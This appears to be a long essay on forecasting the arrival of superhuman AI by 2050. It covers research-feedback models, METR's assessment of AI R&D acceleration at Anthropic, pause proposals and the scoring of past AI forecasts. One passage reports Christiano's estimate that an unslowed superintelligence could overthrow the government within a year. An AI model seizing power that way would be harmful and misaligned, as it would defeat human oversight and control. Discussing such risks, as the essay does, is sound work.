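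The formula also assumes that faster thinking is all that research needs, but researchers have to run experiments, and those need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With computing fixed, doubling the AI's ability speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1.8.

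| *r* | Ten doublings if labour is all that matters | Ten doublings if experiments need fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 6.3 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 59 years |
| 0.7 | 53 years | 525 years |

So the date is much harder to forecast if AI does the research. A forecaster can still estimate the chance of a given date by using a range for *r*, without knowing its value or which ideas the machines will have. Suppose that AI takes over all the research at the end of 2030, and that superhuman intelligence is ten doublings away. If labour is all that matters, *r* must be at least about 0.83 to get there by the end of 2050. A forecaster who spreads their belief evenly between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale would put the chance of that at 67%. If they also think that experiments depend on a fixed amount of hardware, and that their range doesn't account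 for this, *r* must be at least 1.3 and the chance falls to 45%. Hardware would probably improve during those twenty years, which would raise both chances.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, people could argue about research feedback only in theory. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

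Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. But AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

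Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in its private report was just below 2.

A doubling may not sound dramatic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves:

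- A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
- If labour and computing matter equally in finding better algorithms, and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
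- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the speed-up needed today is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that only labour has sped up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double software progress on their own (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5), but only twice as fast if their computing power also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute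 was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out extra computing power for experiments, which a company can expand without expanding its training runs at the same rate. The objection also affects how long the acceleration can last, because a company can't keep buying chips as fast as its AI improves.

The acceleration might have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the new rate in 2027, whereas research feedback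 should make them rise faster and faster.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

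This could be research feedback at a second company, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human progress at once and use computing power it could not use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

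A model can also improve a lot without a change in its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Now loss may be falling faster without a matching speedup in ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of ability don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast.

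### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The evidence from Anthropic changed many forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80% of METR's acceleration to AI gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

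They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

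When an estimate falls in a range to which a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the estimate is probably wrong. If someone trusted the August model and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to get such a result if the speed-up were real than if it weren't, their odds that it is real go from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of only 29%. Anyone who treats the speed-up as established has to trust the model much less. Yet one of the new forecasts, with a median date of February 2027, comes from running that model and keeping only the simulations in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November. Those simulations come from the model's extreme tail, so the group's simpler extrapolations, which mostly range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, seem more trustworthy.

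Other forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

A sceptic could fairly say that people who move their forecast by a year or more after reading one report didn't know the date. But such revisions matter much less to a forecast of whether superhuman intelligence will arrive by 2050. Someone whose median moves from 2029 to 2027 has learned a lot about the next three years but may hardly change their probability of arrival by 2050, because they had already put most of the probability on earlier dates.

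### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger revision. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of Patel's evidence concerns AI companies' own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Sarma and colleagues had suggested that people with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Leading work may not be the same as automating it, but that threshold no longer seems far off.

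Patel relies more on mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want to know which method trains a better model. An AI could make a lot of progress on that by persistently combining existing ideas.

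The comparison leaves out how much computing it takes to check an idea. Checking a proof takes a computer almost none, but researchers may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new method works at large scale. If there are far more ideas than chips to test them on, somebody has to choose which ones to test, and METR has found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

One reader, who used AI every day at work and saw no sign of what Patel forecast, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI first becoming good at AI research and then fixing such weaknesses.

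Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this would happen so quickly. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his discussion with Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He says they differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own software with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. For this to produce about ten years of progress in six months, the feedback would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before fading. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to expect that, and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years.

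Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that AI's remaining limitations, such as its need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks AI can do a lot of research without setting off a runaway acceleration if chips and data remain scarce (as in the right-hand column of the table above).

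Erdil's position is better supported for now, because the measured acceleration happened while Anthropic was still adding computing power, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed amount. Still, his median of 2040 gives full automation an even chance of arriving by then, ten years before the deadline. His disagreement with Kokotajlo matters much more for plans for 2028 than for questions about the middle of the century.

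### Forecasts that change the date

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Worries like this helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy's forecast may have been a good one that failed because people acted on it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which a king tries to escape a prophecy and so brings it about.

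Many forecasters of superhuman AI are trying to change the outcome they forecast. Lifland and colleagues follow their 2027 forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano also wants a pause. If companies agree to one, both forecasts will look wrong to anyone who forgets that they assumed no slowdown.

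Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. Lorica notes two problems that Anthropic raised with limiting pretraining. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Either would make the delay in the arrival of superhuman intelligence shorter than the wait.

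Forecasts can also bring the date forward. An investor who believes that superhuman AI is three years away may put in more money, and a government that thinks a rival is close may start a crash programme. Companies worry that publishing the evidence behind forecasts could help their competitors. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's evidence that could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. The public therefore has less evidence to forecast with, partly because publishing it could change the date.

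A forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a forecast and still be accurate. Suppose that someone publishes a probability *p* of superhuman intelligence by 2050, and that alarming forecasts lead to stricter rules, so that the true probability becomes 0.9 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 90% would make the true probability 45%, but publishing 60% would be accurate, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If high forecasts instead sped up a race to build it, the true probability might be 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Publishing 90% would then make it 75%, and 60% would again be the accurate forecast. Herbert Simon, who made the 1957 prediction about chess, showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists as long as people's reaction to it has no sudden jumps. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a similar result in the same year.

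No single probability can be accurate if publishing it changes the outcome sharply enough. Suppose that governments will ban superhuman AI if the published probability is 50% or more, and that a ban would cut the true probability from 70% to 20%. A forecaster who publishes 70% causes the ban, one who publishes 20% prevents it, and any other number is wrong for the same reason. But the forecaster can publish two numbers, 70% without a ban and 20% with one, and both remain accurate whatever governments decide. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because they also show decision-makers what difference their choices would make. However, only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.

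How much people's reactions matter also depends on the deadline. A five-year pause starting in 2027 could easily decide whether superhuman AI arrives before 2030. It would move Erdil's median for full automation from 2040 to 2045 at most, which is still before 2050. Someone with Kokotajlo's views would consider arrival by 2050 unlikely only if governments kept an effective ban in place for more than twenty years, while the chips and knowledge needed to break it probably became easier to get.

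## How past forecasts of AI have scored

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but people have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed without it. Forecasters have also answered narrower questions about exams, benchmarks and revenue whose answers became known in the last few years, and AI mostly did better than they expected. Sceptics usually cite the missed dates, while people who expect superhuman intelligence soon cite the recent questions.

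### Ninety-five published dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute found in a literature search. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year by which AI had even odds of arriving, he used that year. If they gave a date only for superintelligence or for a partial form of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

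Predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so at least one in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. The dates also clustered, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A date that far off makes the forecaster's work sound relevant but won't be proved wrong during their current career.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs'. They counted 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) in the 16-to-25-year band. This became one of the study's best-known findings, but it came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column used to separate the two groups recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. The label "expert authority" covered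 both experts who relied on their own intuition and amateurs who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and said that the decision to publish the data had made it possible.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people actually did:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
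|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups are very different, but that doesn't mean the AGI researchers knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The groups are also tiny. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions, has only 13 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000, with median dates of 2033 and 2051. AI Impacts also compared the published dates with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys often gave later dates, by about a decade, probably because people with a startling date in mind are more likely to publish it.

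Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, is probably false, or at least too weak to explain much. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it. The theory also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

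The twenty-year cluster is harder to interpret, because good forecasters would also have clustered there if AI really was twenty years away. The cluster is evidence of bias only if it stays twenty years ahead as time passes. AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are a weak test of whether the cluster moves. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all giving waits shorter than the median of thirty years.

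The study also could not measure accuracy. By 2012 only 15 of the predictions had failed. Until someone builds human-level AI, a predicted date for it can fail only by being too early, so the failures were bound to make forecasters look too optimistic. The median date of all the predictions was 2030, which may still turn out to be about right.

### The 2022 tournament

Questions about particular achievements can show errors in both directions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

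| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

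These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines were. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

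The superforecasters' good record on other subjects therefore did not carry over to AI. One likely reason is that many of the questions that earned them their reputation were about politics, where the safest guess is often that little will change.

### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who answered in 2025 had seen the earlier surprises and could have corrected for them. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and some others with what had happened by October 2026.

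| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
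| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so a typical member did worse than these figures suggest. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

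He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread benchmark scores by looking at the points gained instead of the rate of doubling. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months and adds two points for each later half-year expects 10% after another eighteen months. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it will be 32%. It can then double only once more, because the maximum is 100%.

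Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some reason to welcome evidence that forecasts have been too low. But he and the rest of the panel made these forecasts before anyone knew the results, and he reports that his own $225 billion revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high.

Forecasters have overestimated some AI progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey that 421 people answered around the end of 2024. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

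### Mathematics in 2026

The largest miss so far is the forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem like these, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a slightly later date, about 2054, even though AI had progressed rapidly during the year.

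On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity in finite time, at which point the equations for its motion break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

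Ten weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", he wrote in a statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had checked the steps, and two others had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

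Other forecasters were less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers, but still too pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI had its model try all six open problems, but its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

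There is a dispute about how independently OpenAI's system found the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster had also used AI extensively, so the dispute hardly affects the date, though it matters a great deal for who deserves the credit. The pair announced a stronger result than OpenAI's in November.

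The human share of the work matters more when a question has strict rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035. A proof that a mathematician found with Claude might never count, and OpenAI's proof could count only after it appeared in a journal.

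### AI 2027 and the company leaders

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated, numerical predictions that ends with superintelligence by the close of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, 13 months of developments in the scenario would take 20 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. Todd estimates the pace at 70–90%.

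Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, the leading company, Anthropic, had revenue of around $65 billion, far above the $38 billion predicted for the leading company.

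METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall figure of 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% or a median of 84% by averaging over individual predictions. The choice of averaging method affects the overall figure about as much as the extra months of data do.

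Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they chose the less flattering average and published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so critics can repeat the grading. Self-grading can be unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2014 that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good when volunteers assessed them, but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Even 65% is a good score for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. If everything happened at a constant 75% of the predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028 instead of late 2027. But the predictions graded so far cover the period before AI takes over AI research. Most of the scenario's dramatic events come after that, and accuracy in the early part is only weak evidence for the rest.

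Some company leaders made simpler forecasts and did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three failures for 2025:

- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human
- the forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code
- the forecast by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce.

The other settled failure dates from 2016, when the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that the advice was bad. This growth is only indirect evidence about the forecast, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists after a program had become better at reading scans.

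Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true. It was the Olympiad gold medal, on which Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, so it is not a fair sample of forecasts about AI, or even of those by company leaders. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure. That is reasonable for a claim about 2025, but a year's delay would hardly matter for a claim about 2050.

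### Benchmarks, jobs and GDP

Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects much more accurately than its benchmark results. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. This could mean that they understand the economy better than they understand AI.

The economic forecasts were easier, though. GDP rarely moves by more than a few per cent in a year, whereas a benchmark score can go from near zero to near perfect in two years. Someone who had never heard of AI would also have predicted roughly normal GDP and employment. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that a rule predicting no change did well in its tournament, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

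Economic forecasts also have a mixed record, because forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue. That error is compatible with accurate GDP forecasts, since revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output and could double again without visibly changing GDP.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into the data companies use for training. Companies also have an incentive to train their models for the tests that customers read about. These problems could partly explain why scores exceeded forecasts while most jobs stayed the same. They can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one down for a model to memorise.

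### How many mistakes?

The superforecasters were wrong about all four achievements in the 2022 tournament. If the questions had been independent, their probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance that all four would happen (0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201). That would be overwhelming evidence against their view of AI.

But the questions weren't independent. Better language models raised scores on every test, so anyone who underestimated them would miss all four. If the achievements always came together, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all four could have been as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. That is still embarrassing, but sensible forecasters are sometimes that unlucky.

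Correlation weakens the evidence from a run of misses, just as it limits the benefit of pooling forecasts. If the results have an average correlation of 0.5, ten misses count as only about 1.8 independent ones. Training models to reason through problems with checkable answers improved results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and the prize problems, so the correlation among these results may well be higher than 0.5.

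Forecasters seem to have made more than one mistake. Those who answered in 2022 did not foresee the progress that followed GPT-4, and those who answered in 2025 knew about that progress and still expected too little. Repeated revisions in one direction also suggest more than one mistake. On Metaculus, the predicted date of general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed* (If Anyone Builds It). A forecaster who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt it now, so good forecasts shouldn't keep moving the same way. If anything, each year without general AI should push the date slightly later. These errors can fairly be counted as two or three independent mistakes, which is enough to suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate AI but not enough to measure by how much.

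### From two years to 2050

Even if forecasters do underestimate AI, no one knows how much earlier their dates should be. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait about 29 years for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but it took 21 months, so their estimate was about 17 times too long. Dividing the 2023 survey's wait for high-level machine intelligence by 17 moves the forecast from 2047 to early 2025, when no such machine existed.

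The researchers misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI, rather than just underestimating the pace of progress on every task. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a prize problem, and that order was probably wrong. Forecasts about 2050 are especially prone to this kind of mistake, because superhuman intelligence requires the abilities AI gains slowly as well as those it gains quickly.

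The record so far also overrepresents long-range forecasts that were too late. If a milestone forecast for 2054 happens in 2026, the forecast was clearly too late, but nobody will know until 2054 whether it was too early. The few long-range forecasts from 2023 and 2024 that have resolved are mostly ones where the milestone came sooner than expected, so they are a biased sample. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as the one about the 2025 Olympiad, don't have this bias, and forecasters underestimated AI on many of those too.

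Ideally, people could identify good short-range forecasters and trust their long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its tournament and found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Short-range skill may not carry over to long-range questions, or accurate and inaccurate forecasters may differ too little to show whether it does.

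A more useful test will come by 2030, because the tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' 20% for 2050 will look far too low. Otherwise, both groups will have been right to doubt it, and the question about 2050 will stay open.

### Surprise at how and surprise at when

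The record of past forecasts doesn't show that people misjudged when AI would reach a milestone most badly in the cases where its methods surprised them most. We would expect that pattern if being unable to predict AI's methods made it impossible to predict the date.

Chess programs played moves that astonished grandmasters, yet Kurzweil predicted when a computer would beat the world champion to within a year. Simon, who did not use a measured trend, was wrong by thirty years. The winning model at the Mathematical Olympiad used ordinary methods, writing proofs that examiners could mark like a student's, but the date of its success surprised almost everyone.

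People could follow the method used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking as it spins faster, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had been using a similar approach. The date of the solution shocked most forecasters, though not all. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems and might do so within a year and a half. Reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it twenty months after he spoke.

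The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people. Armstrong and Sotala had used the problem in 2012 to illustrate the difference between "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, and insight, which nobody can schedule. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to make the proof readable but gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A proof of that length raises the possibility that machines can sometimes solve by grind what people could solve only by insight. If so, it may become easier to predict from trends in computing power when such problems will be solved, even if nobody can follow the solutions.

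Four famous cases can't establish how often surprise at the method and surprise at the date occur together, but they do show that each can occur without the other.

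## How a forecaster should treat a claim about 2050

If it is possible to forecast when superhuman intelligence will arrive without predicting its actions, a forecaster can treat "superhuman intelligence by 2050" much like any other claim about a future technology. The main tasks are to define exactly what would make the claim true and then to combine accounts of AI progress that can't all be right.

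### Making the claim testable

Armstrong and colleagues count a statement as a prediction only if people who believe it should expect different things from people who don't. The bare claim about 2050 hardly qualifies, because someone could call almost any advanced AI superhuman at something. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence gives a usable version:

*By the end of 2050, there is an AI system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by at least twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional.*

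The forecaster still has to decide whether a secret system in a company's laboratory counts, and whether its running costs matter. In this section, a secret system counts however much it costs to run. If the system had to be on public sale, the claim would be less likely to come true, because a government might forbid the sale.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author had to define the term more precisely before estimating the chance at around 6%. The author also wished that Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps, so that outsiders could check its progress before the deadline.

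No existing test measures the margin in the definition, so people would have to judge it. LEAP settles its AGI question by a majority of its panel. A panel could settle this question too, but its rules would have to last for 24 years. The rules should cover who replaces members who leave and what evidence companies must show. The panel could vote in 2052 on whether the system existed by the end of 2050, so that a true claim isn't counted as false because the members took too long to agree.

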